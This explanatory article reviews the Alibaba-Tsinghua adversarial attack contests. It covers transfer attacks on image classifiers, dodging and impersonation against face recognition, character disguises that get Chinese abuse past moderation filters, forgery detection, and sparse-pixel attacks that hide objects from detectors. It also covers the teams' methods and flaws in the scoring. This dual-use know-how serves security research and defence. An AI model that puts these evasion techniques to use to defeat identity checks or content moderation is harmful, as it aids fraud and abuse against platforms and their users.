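A photograph that fools the validation group at 6 brightness levels is submitted with nearly invisible changes, and only the hardest cases reach 64, a quarter of the brightness range. The 1% threshold is stricter than requiring only a wrong label. With 1,000 classes, a network can choose the wrong label while still giving the right one a probability of 30%, but such a narrow failure might not carry over to the hidden model. Raising the threshold makes the changes less visible, but the pictures then fool the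 hidden model less often.

How well the method works depends on how the attacker divides the surrogates. If the two groups are too alike, the validation group fails as soon as the training group does, and the search stops too early. AdvRandom's paper gives a formula for choosing the split, which needs no access to the target and is based on how readily attacks transfer between each pair of networks. It favours splits in which the networks differ both within and between groups. Across many possible splits, the formula's value had an average correlation of about −0.82 with the attack's score, so splits with lower values tended to do better.

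In the team's own test on 1,000 photographs, the best fixed-budget version of the attack fooled a hidden network 63.9% of the time. The adaptive version fooled it 69.4% of the time, with smaller changes. The paper gives the size of the changes as an average of 1/ε, which corresponds to a fixed budget of about 8.7 levels for the fixed-budget version and 7.4 for the adaptive one. However, the team chose the threshold for this test by checking results against the network that was meant to be hidden. The fixed-budget attack was also tuned, so the comparison seems fair, but an attacker with no such feedback should expect lower success rates for both.

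### The other leading entries

GoodAdv, which finished second, had the most unusual method. It worked on the Fourier transform of each photograph, strengthening or weakening individual patterns until the surrogates failed. The fine patterns changed fastest, because people are less sensitive to them. All three colour channels shared the same adjustments, which limited changes of colour. This may also explain why the team fooled the first-stage models with only 46% of its pictures, since the organisers blurred every picture before classifying it and blurring removes fine patterns first. (The fifth-placed defence in the 2019 challenge had exploited the same weakness by filtering them out.)

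DemiguiseWoo, in third place, built picture quality into its attack, which raised the surrogates' loss while keeping down both the LPIPS distance and the average squared change in the pixels. It also left the edges of objects, where changes would be easier to see, partly untouched. Yajie Wang, one of the team's members, also wrote a paper on the idea with a different group of co-authors. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Demiguise Attack* that pixel measures match human vision poorly because they treat every pixel as independent of its neighbours. Attacks guided by LPIPS can make much larger changes that look more like a shift in lighting or contrast than like noise.

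Advers finished fourth with gradient refining and a budget of 32/255. The team had used momentum while scoring was automated, but dropped it for the final because the noise was too visible to people. Setting the budget for the overall change to an image (the l2 measure) had fooled more models but left odd blotches, so in the final the team limited the change to each pixel instead.

The fifth team, fangzheng00, added random rotations of up to 30 degrees to the three standard techniques and kept to a budget of 16 levels. The sixth, green hand, also drew on published transfer attacks.

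Surprisingly for an unrestricted contest, four of the top five entries limited how much each pixel could change. AdvRandom, Advers and fangzheng00 set an explicit limit. DemiguiseWoo's settings had the same effect, because its 50 steps could move a pixel by no more than about 17 levels in total. GoodAdv's attack was the only one that a per-pixel limit doesn't describe well.

### What decided the final ranking

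In the final, the five markers' votes and grades replaced FID and LPIPS. A successful picture scored nothing if most of the markers thought its meaning had changed. Otherwise it scored its average quality mark divided by 5, so a picture with marks of 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2 earned 0.6 points. The highest possible total was 5,000.

The published scale for the marks is almost certainly reversed. Chen and colleagues define 1 as the highest quality and 5 as very poor, but under their formula a mark of 5 earns the most points, which would reward poor image quality. AdvRandom's members treat 5 as the best mark. Their team had both the highest average mark and the best machine-measured quality in the second stage, which also suggests that higher marks meant better images.

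The marks were low. AdvRandom averaged 2.85 per successful picture, slightly below the middle grade, "so so", when the scale is read with higher marks as better. Pictures whose meaning had changed counted as zero in this average, so those that kept their meaning scored somewhat higher.

Chen and colleagues attribute GoodAdv's second place to the good visual quality of most of its pictures, but their own figures support this only in part. We can calculate a team's average mark from its final score and success rate. For fangzheng00, the published success rate of 78.38% means that 3,919 pictures succeeded, so its 1,805 points give an average of 2.30 (1,805 × 5 ÷ 3,919). GoodAdv's final success rate is missing, but AdvRandom's members write that their average of 2.85 beat "the runner-up" at 2.3. Whether they mean the team in second place or the team with the next-best quality, GoodAdv's average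 can't have been higher than about 2.3. To reach 2,114 points, it must have fooled the classifiers with at least 92% of its pictures.

| Team | Success, stage one | Success, stage two | Machine score, stage two | Quality factor, stage two | Final score | Success, final | Average mark, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 87.0% | 82.8% | 74.93 | 0.905 | 2,210 | About 78% | 2.85 |
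| GoodAdv | 46.1% | 76.0% | 57.32 | 0.754 | 2,114 | At least 92% | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 92.8% | 76.6% | 63.31 | 0.827 | 1,861 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Advers | 95.1% | 80.0% | 66.27 | 0.828 | 1,816 | 95.5% | 1.90 |
| fangzheng00 | 78.3% | 80.0% | 56.37 | 0.705 | 1,805 | 78.4% | 2.30 |

GoodAdv beat fangzheng00 because it fooled the models more often, though its pictures looked no better on average. It beat Advers, which had a similar success rate, because its pictures earned higher marks for quality. Quality most clearly decided the result for AdvRandom, which won because its pictures earned much higher marks, even though it fooled the models less often than GoodAdv or Advers.

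Chen and colleagues also write that GoodAdv had the lowest score of the five in both early stages, but fangzheng00 scored lower in the second. They give some final scores before the division by 5 and others after it, so GoodAdv has 10,567.8 points in one place and 2,114 in another. Neither mistake affects the ranking.

Only the ten highest scorers in the second stage qualified for the final without being chosen by the committee. According to yufengzhe1, Advers came tenth. It scored 66.27, and GoodAdv, DemiguiseWoo and fangzheng00 all scored lower. If that rank is right, those three reached the final only because the committee chose them.

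This makes it more significant that two of GoodAdv's members, Xiao Yang and Wenzhao Xiang, are also listed alongside the organisers. The committee's experts made their recommendations anonymously, and there is no evidence that either man was among them or that the experts favoured the team. But the selection relied on judgement, and it benefited a team with links to the organisers. A statement of who chose the finalists would show whether either man was involved.

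Judging by the results, the committee chose well. Three of its ten picks finished in the top five, ahead of at least eight of the ten teams that had qualified on their machine scores. FID and LPIPS evidently failed to measure much of what the markers cared about, although teams also changed their programs before the final.

### Should attackers have a budget?

Chen and colleagues justify the contest by pointing out that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) had already made this argument and proposed a contest with no limit on how much attackers could change an image. Someone who wants to fool a classifier can rotate a photograph, take another from a different angle, or try many pictures until one works. A model that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail on a slightly rotated picture,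 so testing it only against small changes can make it seem more secure than it is.

AdvRandom's paper has some evidence for this. Besides the attack they entered, the team built one that alters a picture's style. It converts the photograph into a network's internal features, scales their averages and spreads up or down, and converts the result back into a picture with different colours and textures. The team tried both attacks on a feature-denoising network hardened against limited pixel changes and related to the surrogates from the earlier ImageNet round. Its accuracy was 80.3% on unaltered pictures and 78.7% on pictures with transferred pixel noise, but only 47.8% on the restyled ones.

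The main argument for budgets is that they make attacks easy to score. If no pixel has changed by more than 8 levels, a picture of a dog still shows a dog, and nobody needs to check it. Two laboratories can run the same test and compare their results. Without a budget, an attacker could replace the dog with a cat and claim success when the model labels it "cat", so someone has to judge whether each picture still shows what it did before.

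To make that decision reliable, Brown and colleagues reduced the task to telling birds from bicycles, on which people rarely disagree, and counted an attack only if every human judge gave the same answer. They limited each team to ten attacks a day because people had to examine the pictures. Models could abstain when their confidence was low, but a single confident mistake was enough to break a defence.

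Alibaba and Tsinghua attempted a much larger human evaluation with looser rules. They kept all 1,000 ImageNet classes, some of which are hard for a layperson to tell apart, and settled disagreements by majority vote. A finalist with an 80% success rate had 4,000 successful pictures, which required 20,000 votes on meaning and 20,000 quality marks. Twenty such finalists would require 800,000 judgements. No organiser could repeat this every time a contestant uploaded an entry, so the earlier stages needed a formula.

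Including FID and LPIPS in the scoring formula created another form of budget for changes to an image. Contestants lost points for every visible change, and most concluded that faint noise was the best strategy. They could also target a measure directly, as DemiguiseWoo did with LPIPS. But Wang, Wu and colleagues, whose attack also relies on LPIPS, call comparing images a wide-open problem, because people's judgements of similarity are subjective and depend on context.

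The track is therefore better evidence of how well bounded noise transfers than of what an unrestricted attacker could do. AdvRandom's style attack is more relevant to unrestricted attacks, but the markers graded a different attack. The claim that people would still recognise the restyled pictures is based on the examples printed in the paper.

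## Attacks on face recognition, abusive-text filters and forgery detectors

Three of the early rounds dealt with checks that a platform runs on its own users: whether a face matches an account, whether a message is abusive, and whether an uploaded certificate is genuine. These rounds are the most poorly documented in the series. The organisers of the 2021 tracks wrote reports, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, but none is known for these three.

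Even the numbering of the rounds comes from passing references. Yao Cheng, a master's student at the Beijing Institute of Technology, gave the third round's title as "text classification adversarial attack" in the lecture slides *单词级文本对抗攻击* ("Word-level adversarial attacks on text") (程, 2023). *Deep Learning-based Forgery Attack on Document Images* (Zhao, Chen and Huang, 2021) cites the fifth round as "Counterattacks on Forged Images". That leaves the first two rounds for face recognition and ImageNet classifiers, probably in that order.

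### How a face check compares two photographs

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. That doesn't suit a face check, because new customers sign up every day and nobody wants to retrain the model for each of them. Instead, a neural network turns every photograph into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. Its developers train it so that photographs of one person point in similar directions and photographs of different people don't. The system then accepts a customer if

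s(a, b) = f(a) · f(b) / ( ‖f(a)‖ ‖f(b)‖ ) ≥ t

Here f is the network, a is the new photograph, b is the one on file, and t is a threshold the operator chooses. The similarity s is 1 if the two embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Some systems instead measure the distance between embeddings and accept a pair if it is below a threshold, which works in much the same way.

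Since there is no label to get wrong, the attacker works on the similarity itself. In a dodging attack, people alter their own photograph to lower its similarity to the one on file, so that the system fails to recognise them. A banned seller might do this to open a new account. In an impersonation attack, they raise the similarity to someone else's photograph. With x as the attacker's photograph and δ as the change, the two problems are:

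dodging: min over δ of s(x + δ, own photograph), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

impersonation: max over δ of s(x + δ, victim's photograph), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

PGD can solve either problem by following the gradient of s instead of the gradient of a classifier's loss. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, two photographs of Anna have a similarity of 0.6, and Anna and Ben have a similarity of 0.05. Anna dodges the check once the similarity between her photographs falls below 0.3, whichever way her embedding moves. To pass as Ben, she has to raise her similarity to him from 0.05 to 0.3, so her embedding has to move towards his.

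The operator can't stop both attacks by adjusting the threshold. Raising it makes impersonation harder but dodging easier, and also locks out more honest customers.

In a dodging attack, if the attacker has only one photograph and compares it with itself, the similarity starts at 1, its maximum. The gradient there is zero, so the first step has no direction. PGD's random starting point avoids this problem, as does using a second photograph of the same person.

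### What happened to face recognition after Alibaba's contest

It is unclear whether Alibaba's contestants had to evade recognition, impersonate someone else, or both. The perturbation budget, the scoring and the leading entries are also unknown, so the contest provides no evidence of how secure face recognition was at the time.

*Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition* (2022) reports tests on TALFW, a set of pictures from the benchmark Labeled Faces in the Wild with adversarial noise added. The noise came from DFANet, an attack designed for face recognition, and the altered pairs fooled the commercial services of Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++. The services received the pictures directly as digital files, so the noise did not have to remain effective when photographed.

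In the same paper, adversarial training, the standard defence, barely improved a recogniser's performance on TALFW compared with no defence. The developers had trained the model on examples from one attack and tested it on examples from another, so the narrow training may partly explain the failure. But a platform can't choose which attack it will face. The paper's own method removes the effect of the noise before the photograph reaches the recogniser, so an operator can add it to an existing system.

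In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) describe a contest in which entrants defended against attacks. It had one track for detecting attacks and another for resilience to them. It used ten attack methods, so a defence fitted to only one was less likely to do well. Attacks are also still improving. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Diverse Parameters Augmentation*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2025) note that face recognition models remain vulnerable, and they vary the surrogate model's parameters to try to make attacks transfer better.

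### Why a sentence has no tiny change

Cheng uses a one-hot code to show why pixel budgets don't apply to text. The code represents each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 in that character's own position. If 00001 stands for 道 ("way"), changing one more digit to 1 gives 00011, which doesn't represent any character, let alone one slightly different from 道.

A language model represents each word or character as a vector of numbers, so a white-box attacker can compute a gradient. But a small step along that gradient produces a vector that matches no real word. The attacker then has to substitute a nearby real word, which may undo the effect of the step.

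Readers also notice changes to text more easily than changes to pixels. A swapped word is in plain view, so the attacker tries to keep the meaning instead of hiding the change. Cheng writes the condition roughly as follows, with x as the original text, x′ as the altered one and y as the correct label:

f(x′) ≠ y, while sim(x, x′) > ℓ

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the vectors that a neural network produces from the two sentences. Many face recognition systems use the same measure. The threshold ℓ takes the place of a perturbation budget.

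Choosing the words then becomes a search problem. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five possible substitutes, there are 6²⁰ versions of the sentence, or about 3.7 quadrillion, which is too many to test. One attack that Cheng explains uses particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a group of altered sentences and repeatedly changes their words. At first, the changes mostly move each sentence towards its own best earlier version, and later mostly towards the best version found so far in the whole group.

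The other attack, CLARE, uses a masked language model, which predicts missing words from their context. At each position, CLARE can replace a word, insert a new one or merge two neighbours into one. It keeps only words that the language model gives a probability above 0.005 and that hold the sentence's similarity to the original above 0.7. On average, 42 of the 50,265 words in the vocabulary meet both conditions. CLARE then uses the one that most reduces the target's confidence in the correct label.

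A 20-word sentence allows about 60 such edits. With 42 words for each, there are roughly 2,500 candidates, probably far more than anyone could post on a shopping site unnoticed.

One of Cheng's examples shows that whether an edit preserves meaning depends on the classifier's task. Merging two words turns "New York is a beautiful city" into "York is a beautiful city". The sentence is still grammatical and positive, so the correct label stays the same for a sentiment classifier. If the classifier sorts travel articles by country, the correct label changes, so the edit is not a valid attack.

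### Disguised characters in Chinese

Most ways to evade a filter in Chinese don't depend on synonyms, and they fall into three broad categories. Writers can replace a character with one that sounds the same, which is easy because Mandarin has far fewer syllables than characters. They can use one that looks similar, since many characters share a component. They can also split a character into its parts, because some parts are characters themselves and readers can recombine them by eye.

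These disguises work because a text classifier usually stores a separate vector for each character, and that vector doesn't reflect how the character looks or sounds unless developers add that information. People reading the message know both and use that knowledge without effort.

Cheng notes that attacks on individual letters often succeed in English but that a spell checker easily catches them. Spell checking offers less protection in Chinese. A misspelled English word usually isn't in the dictionary, but a wrong Chinese character is still a real character, so only the context reveals the mistake.

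*Enhancing Model Robustness By Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge Into Semantic Representation* (2021), whose contact author worked at Alibaba, gives a further reason why defences for English don't carry over to Chinese. Chinese has no spaces between words, and each character has a meaning that changes greatly with context. A single disguised character can therefore also make a model split the neighbouring text into the wrong words. The paper shows posts that users had disguised and that got past the moderation systems of Baidu and Netease. These are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often such posts get through.

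The defence in that paper is a graph that connects characters to others that sound or look like them. The model uses the graph to give a disguised character a representation closer to that of the original. The approach depends on the graph containing the right connections, and users keep inventing new substitutions.

The similarity condition works badly for this kind of text. If a writer replaces a character in an insult with a lookalike, the network that computes sim may treat the result as a meaningless string and give it a low score, even though readers still understand the insult. Conversely, removing "not" from a sentence reverses its meaning but may leave the two vectors close together. Scoring a contest on Chinese abuse would have required either a formula that dealt with both errors or human judges, which the organisers used for images in 2021.

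How Alibaba handled this is unknown. The third round's target models and scoring are undocumented, as is any defence stage. The slide with the contest's title also describes attackers fooling an abuse filter while keeping the insult intact. That description is a student's illustration rather than a copy of the rules, though it fits a contest on abusive text.

Researchers in China were still developing such attacks in 2025. In *Multimodal adversarial example generation method for Chinese text classification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods relied on a single way of finding the important words and a single way of changing them. Their method chooses which words to change by combining the classifier's confidence with how varied a language model's predictions are for the missing word. It then changes them using shape, sound and meaning together, so a filter that can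 only undo soundalikes would miss the other changes.

### The forged-image round

The fifth round was about tampered documents. *CTP-Net* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which later used the round's data, reports 3,005 falsified images in nine categories, including contracts, business certificates and trademark licences. Each came with a mask, a second image marking the forged pixels. The forgers had processed the pictures in undisclosed ways to make detection harder.

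Sources disagree about what contestants in the fifth round had to do. Liao and colleagues describe it ambiguously as "an adversarial attack competition against document image forgery". Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Image Forgery Detection over Online Social Network Shared Images*, refer to the same Tianchi page as a competition in detecting forged certificates. Their account is the most useful because their University of Macau team entered a detector and did well, which would not have been possible in a contest that scored attacks. Contestants therefore probably had to find the forged areas, although there may also have been a separate attack stage.

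The Macau team wrote that its detector had "won the top ranking", but the notes to its code give its rank as third. The phrase may mean only that the detector was among the best.

The contest's metric is undocumented, but later researchers have mostly used two measures that compare the predicted area with the true one. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap of the two areas by the total area they cover together. The F1 score combines precision, the share of marked pixels that are really forged, and recall, the share of forged pixels that the model marks. If 10,000 pixels are forged and a model marks 10,000 pixels, half of them correctly, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Its IoU is 5,000 ÷ 15,000, or about 0.33.

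Liao and colleagues' network came close to that on the contest's images, with an F1 of 0.45 and an IoU of 0.31. The table compares it with four earlier methods.

| Method | F1 on the contest's images |
|---|---|
| MT-Net | 0.07 |
| NoiPri | 0.07 |
| TS-Net | 0.30 |
| DFCN | 0.38 |
| CTP-Net (Liao and colleagues) | 0.45 |

The comparison isn't entirely even, because Liao and colleagues retrained DFCN on their own data but used MT-Net and NoiPri as released and took TS-Net's score from its paper. Extra training data helped DFCN much more than it helped their own network. They generated 4,138 extra forgeries from only 50 genuine trademark documents, and training on these first raised DFCN's score from 0.11 to 0.38 and their own network's from 0.41 to 0.45.

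A crude baseline is a program that marks the whole of every picture as forged. Its recall is always perfect and its precision equals the forged share of the picture, so its F1 is 0.67 when half the picture is forged. Based on the sizes of the forged areas that Liao and colleagues report, it would average an F1 of roughly 0.25 on the contest's images, well above MT-Net and NoiPri and not far below TS-Net.

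Small forgeries are the hardest to detect. CTP-Net's F1 was 0.32 when the forged area was up to 10% of the image, against 0.62 when it was 50% to 100%. Images with the largest forgeries made up only 3% of a test set of about 300, so the higher score depends on around nine pictures. Those with the smallest made up 38%, and they are probably the most important group in practice, because changing a name or a date can be enough to make a certificate useful to a fraudster. Liao and colleagues found mistakes in the masks, which an algorithm had produced, and these may account for some of the low scores.

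### Detecting forgeries after compression

The Macau team focused on a problem that involves no attacker. Social networks shrink and compress the pictures people upload, and this wipes out many of the faint traces that a forgery detector relies on. The team's solution was a variation on adversarial training:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + c + u, y) ]

Here x is a forged picture, y is its mask, c is the noise a platform is known to add, and u is anything else the platform might do.

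To train on realistic values of c, the team needed many pictures that had passed through a social network. Uploading them all was impractical, partly because Weibo bans accounts that upload too much in a short time, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the platform's processing, with JPEG compression built in at the quality levels Facebook uses. This network is similar to an attacker's surrogate model, but it imitates the platform's image processing rather than its classifier.

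The Macau team reasoned that the unknown noise, u, matters only when it makes the detector fail, and they used gradients to find noise that does. They averaged the gradient directions over earlier training images and drew random noise around that average. Ordinary adversarial training searches for the worst change to each picture separately. The Macau method uses one shared direction, which takes less computation but presumably gives less protection against an attack on a particular picture.

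Printing and scanning a forged document can also hide the traces of editing. Zhao and colleagues, at Shenzhen University, used a neural network to edit the text on identity cards, then printed the results and scanned them again. All ten forgeries, a small sample of a single card type, passed the checks of Baidu, Tencent and Megvii's Face++. Face++ put the probability of editing at 0.009 for one card and at zero for the other nine. Zhao and colleagues list Alibaba among China's popular document-checking platforms, but not among those that detected tampered or recaptured identity cards.

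Alibaba Security continued this work with a two-track Tianchi contest, which it organised with two Chinese universities for a document analysis conference, according to DataFunTalk's *ICDAR 2023 Competition on Detecting Tampered Text in Images*. Others have since run similar contests. Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues (2025) describe one on identity documents in *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*. IPLab, an Italian image-processing laboratory, had entrants attack deepfake detectors by altering the fakes in ways that barely changed how they looked. Ju, Zhang and Qi (2026) write in *A Comprehensive Review of Text Image Tampering Detection and Localization* that generative AI is making tampering with text in images more sophisticated and harder to notice.

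Defences against deliberate attacks on forgery detectors came late. Such an attack adds noise to a forged picture so that the detector marks the wrong pixels or none at all. *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization* (2025) presents what it describes as the first reported adversarial defence for locating forgeries. The defence adds a second perturbation to counteract the first, which largely restores the detector's accuracy on attacked pictures and hardly affects its accuracy on unattacked forgeries. The Macau team had trained its detector on adversarial noise three years earlier, but to handle the effects of social networks on pictures rather than attacks by forgers.

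## Hiding objects from detectors by changing few pixels

An object detector, unlike an image classifier, outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. A platform can use these boxes to locate a small logo in a crowded photograph, which was the task in the later logo round. In the fourth round of the Security AI Challenger series, contestants had to alter photographs so that detectors output as few boxes as possible, ideally none.

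The round's official name was the Alibaba-Tsinghua Adversarial Challenge on Object Detection. The organisers called it the world's first contest to combine white-box and black-box attacks on several detectors, and said they wanted to expose the weaknesses of such models and alert the people working on them. FenHua (2020) reproduces their announcement in *DetDak*, the notes to the seventh-placed team's code.

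### Why it is hard to make every box disappear

Contestants could inspect two of the four detectors, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. YOLOv4, a one-stage detector, computes a position, a label and a confidence for thousands of candidate boxes across the picture in a single pass, and keeps those with a confidence above 0.5. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each one as a type of object or as background. In the contest, it kept a region if the most probable class was an object with a probability above 0.3. Both detectors then delete any box that overlaps heavily with a more confident one, so each object normally ends up with one box.

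An attacker can fool a classifier by pushing one label above another, but hiding every object from a detector requires pushing all the candidate boxes below the confidence threshold at the same time. Suppose two overlapping boxes surround a dog, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.9. The detector outputs only the first. If an attack lowers that box to 0.4 and leaves the other alone, the detector outputs the second box instead and still reports the dog.

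Faster R-CNN was harder to fool than YOLOv4. *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection*, Bao's paper on the fourth-placed entry, reports that Faster R-CNN generates more than 100,000 candidate regions, over ten times as many as YOLOv4. Its confidence threshold is also lower, so an attacker has to reduce each box's score further.

Other attacks on detectors aim to lower mean average precision, the usual measure of a detector's accuracy, which is easier than hiding an object. *RPAttack* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that any wrong label or misplaced box lowers that measure. To hide an object, an attack must make the detector output nothing for it.

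### The rules and the score

The organisers supplied about 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, each resized to 500 × 500 pixels. Contestants could change at most 2% of each picture's pixels, or 5,000 out of 250,000, and the changed pixels had to form no more than ten connected patches. Pixels that touched only at a corner counted as connected. Each changed pixel could take any colour. Under this l0 budget, the changes were few but easy to see.

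For one picture and one detector, the score was:

S = (1 − min(B, B′) / B) × (2 − P / 5000)

Here B is the number of boxes the detector outputs for the original picture, B′ is the number it outputs for the altered one, and P is the number of changed pixels. If an attack reduces 10 boxes to 2 by changing 1,000 pixels, the first factor is 0.8, the second is 1.8, and the score is 1.44. The organisers added up the scores over all pictures and all four detectors, so the total could approach but not reach 8,000.

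The formula rewarded using few pixels almost as much as removing boxes. Removing all 10 boxes with the full 5,000 pixels would earn 1 point, while removing 8 with 1,000 pixels would earn 1.44. In the second case, removing the last two boxes would raise the score only if it took fewer than 1,800 extra pixels.

The formula is also flawed because it counts boxes without checking what they contain. If an attack hides the only person in a picture but makes the detector draw a box around empty pavement, B and B′ are both 1 and the score is zero.

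### The winning method

The team green hand won with 3,761 points. Its method looks for the few pixels that matter most and joins them with thin lines. For each picture, the program worked roughly as follows:

1. Run the picture through YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN and compute the gradient of their combined loss.
2. Select the k pixels with the largest gradients.
3. Starting from one of these at random, draw a line to its nearest neighbour, and repeat until the selected pixels form few enough patches.
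4. Change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Return to step 1 with the altered picture, up to about ten times or until the score stops rising, and keep the best result.

Green hand used "warm" restarts, which continue from the previous result instead of a new starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that the loss at first changes a lot for some objects in a picture and hardly at all for others. If the program chose all its pixels at the beginning, it would use them on the first group and leave the other objects detectable.

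The lines keep the attack within the ten-patch limit while changing few pixels. A line joining two pixels that are 100 apart changes about 100 pixels, while a filled square of that width would change 10,000, twice the total allowed.

The loss gave more weight to boxes near the threshold. For YOLOv4, a box with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.5 counted ten times as much as one between 0.3 and 0.4, and a thousand times as much as one below 0.2. This focused the attack on boxes that could still reappear. The published formula stops at 0.5, so it doesn't specify a weight for the boxes the detector outputs, which presumably received the highest one.

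The last component was meant to help against the hidden detectors. The program adjusted the number of pixels and the permitted length of the lines to how well a picture had scored on the two visible detectors, where the maximum was 4:

| Score on the visible detectors | Pixels selected (k) | Longest line, in changed pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3.3 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 to 3.3 | 20 | 150 |
| Below 3 | 35 | 500 |

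The reasoning behind these settings is hard to follow. Liu and colleagues write that pictures with few changed pixels are difficult cases for a black-box attack, yet they gave those pictures the fewest pixels. They may have given up on the hidden detectors for such pictures and protected the points they already had.

An attack on YOLOv4 alone scored a little over 2,500, and one on Faster R-CNN alone a little over 2,600. Attacking both surrogates raised the score by about 1,000 points, to about 3,560, and the adjustment for hidden detectors added about 200 more, bringing it to 3,761. An attack can score at most 2,000 points on a single detector, so even the attack on YOLOv4 alone must have scored at least 500 on the other three.

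The winners' paper is three pages long, which may explain some of the gaps. Xiaofei Zhu, one of its authors, also co-edited the volume it appeared in, *Proceedings of the CIKM AnalytiCup 2020* (CEUR Workshop Proceedings, 2021). Because a formula determined the ranking, Zhu's dual role matters only for how independent the paper's review was.

### Crosses, grids and heatmaps

Other leading teams also spread their pixels thinly, but in different shapes. Bao placed a cross on the centre of each detected object, on the theory that detectors depend heavily on that area. Thinner crosses worked better because their arms reached across more of the picture. Against Faster R-CNN, Bao's program first tried to suppress the most confident box. This rarely succeeded, so the program switched to lowering the average confidence of all the boxes to remove as many as possible.

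The runner-up's method, *DPAttack* (2020), uses "diffused" patches shaped like grids or four-pointed stars. Similarly to green hand's restarts, it concentrates on the boxes the detector still outputs.

*Object Hider* (Zhao, Yan and Wei, 2020) describes the seventh-placed entry, from Beihang University, and compares two ways of choosing where to put patches. The first uses a heatmap. At each point in several of the detector's internal layers, the program multiplies the signal's strength by its gradient, so the map is hottest where a strong signal has the most influence on the boxes. In the second, the program attacks each detector separately, notes where the resulting noise is strongest, and chooses the locations by a vote among the detectors. The team added a third public detector, EfficientDet, to the vote.

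| Version | Heatmap | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Basic square patches | 1,390 | 1,507 |
| With patches thinned into grids | 1,936 | 2,400 |
| With grids of several sizes | 2,713 | 3,071 |

These scores cover only the two visible detectors, so the maximum is 4,000. Voting scored higher in every version, but patch shape mattered more. Grids of several sizes roughly doubled both scores, partly because a grid changes fewer pixels than a solid square of the same width.

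Zhang, Wang and Ruan reached a similar conclusion in *Fooling Object Detectors* after their program scored 2,415 and came 17th. It kept a pixel if at least half of its neighbours were also selected, which produces solid blobs. After reviewing the leading solutions, they concluded that lines affect a detector more than blocks do and need fewer pixels. They suspected this is because each of a detector's filters covers a small area, so a block disturbs only a few filters while a line crosses many. A solid square of 5,000 pixels is only about 70 pixels wide, but the same number of pixels in lines one pixel wide could cross the whole picture ten times.

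They also thought that the location of the changes mattered less than their shape. Later tests by Huang and colleagues on pictures of sheep suggest that this depends on the rules. When they could scatter changes freely over 2% of the pixels, random locations worked about as well as locations chosen by gradient. When they were limited to ten patches, random locations removed only 60% of Faster R-CNN's boxes, while locations chosen by gradient removed 95%. YOLOv4 was easier to fool, and random patches removed 87% of its boxes.

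Huang and colleagues' attack moves its patches as it runs and drops the pixels that have changed least. On the contest's pictures, with at most ten patches, it averaged 3.15 points per picture on the visible detectors. They reported 3.00 for *DPAttack* and 2.76 for *Object Hider*. *Object Hider* itself reports 3,071 points for about 1,000 pictures, or about 3.07 per picture, and the reason for the difference is unclear. On another standard collection, without the patch limit, Huang and colleagues' attack removed every box from both detectors' results by changing an average of 0.32% of the pixels. Attackers who have a copy of the detector can therefore hide objects with very small changes.

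### Poor transfer to the hidden detectors

Scores were much lower on detectors the contestants didn't have. Bao's entry scored 1,610 out of 2,000 on YOLOv4 and 1,174 on Faster R-CNN, but only 356 out of 4,000 on the two hidden detectors together. The factor for changed pixels is the same for all four detectors, so the gap comes from how many boxes each detector lost. On an average picture, YOLOv4 lost at least 80% of its boxes, while the hidden detectors lost about a tenth of theirs.

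Bao called this considerable transferability, since the attack used no technique to improve transfer. But some of those boxes may have disappeared because a cross covered part of the object. Drawing crosses of the same size in random colours and counting the boxes again would test this. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) reports a test of this kind on vehicles seen from above. Adding any object of comparable size accounted for much of what researchers commonly report as success in hiding the vehicles.

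Green hand did not publish a breakdown, but the thresholds in its last component suggest that a typical picture earned roughly 3 to 3.3 points on the visible detectors, or 3,000 to 3,300 over the whole set. That would leave about 450 to 750 points from the hidden detectors, which is better than Bao's result but less than a fifth of the maximum.

The hidden detectors probably still affected the ranking. Bao's scores total 3,140, including 2,784 from the visible detectors. The seventh-placed team reported a higher score on the visible detectors, 3,071, but finished lower overall. If both sets of figures describe the final submissions, that team earned at most about 69 points from the hidden detectors.

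The scoring formula discouraged teams from working on transfer. Suppose an attack changes 2,000 pixels, removes every box from the visible detectors and removes 10% from each hidden one. It scores 1.6 × 2.2 = 3.52. If the team changes another 1,000 pixels to improve transfer, the first factor falls to 1.4, and the attack has to remove about 26% of the boxes from each hidden detector to match that score. A criminal has no such reason to limit pixel changes, so the contest probably understates how well a determined attacker could do.

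As with image classifiers, how well an attack transfers between detectors depends on how similar they are. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents patterned clothing designed to hide pedestrians from overhead cameras. A pattern built on YOLOv5 hid people from the older YOLOv2 87% of the time, while patterns built on YOLO models hid them from Faster R-CNN only 4% to 30% of the time. However, the paper also reports 79% for a pattern built on YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Six earlier designs, also built on YOLOv2, hardly affected three newer YOLO versions, which still found at least 92% of the people.

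### What secrecy is worth

Keeping a detector's design secret therefore gives some protection against patches built on public models. This protection is weaker if the secret model is adapted from a public one, because an attacker can guess the model family and build patches using several models from it.

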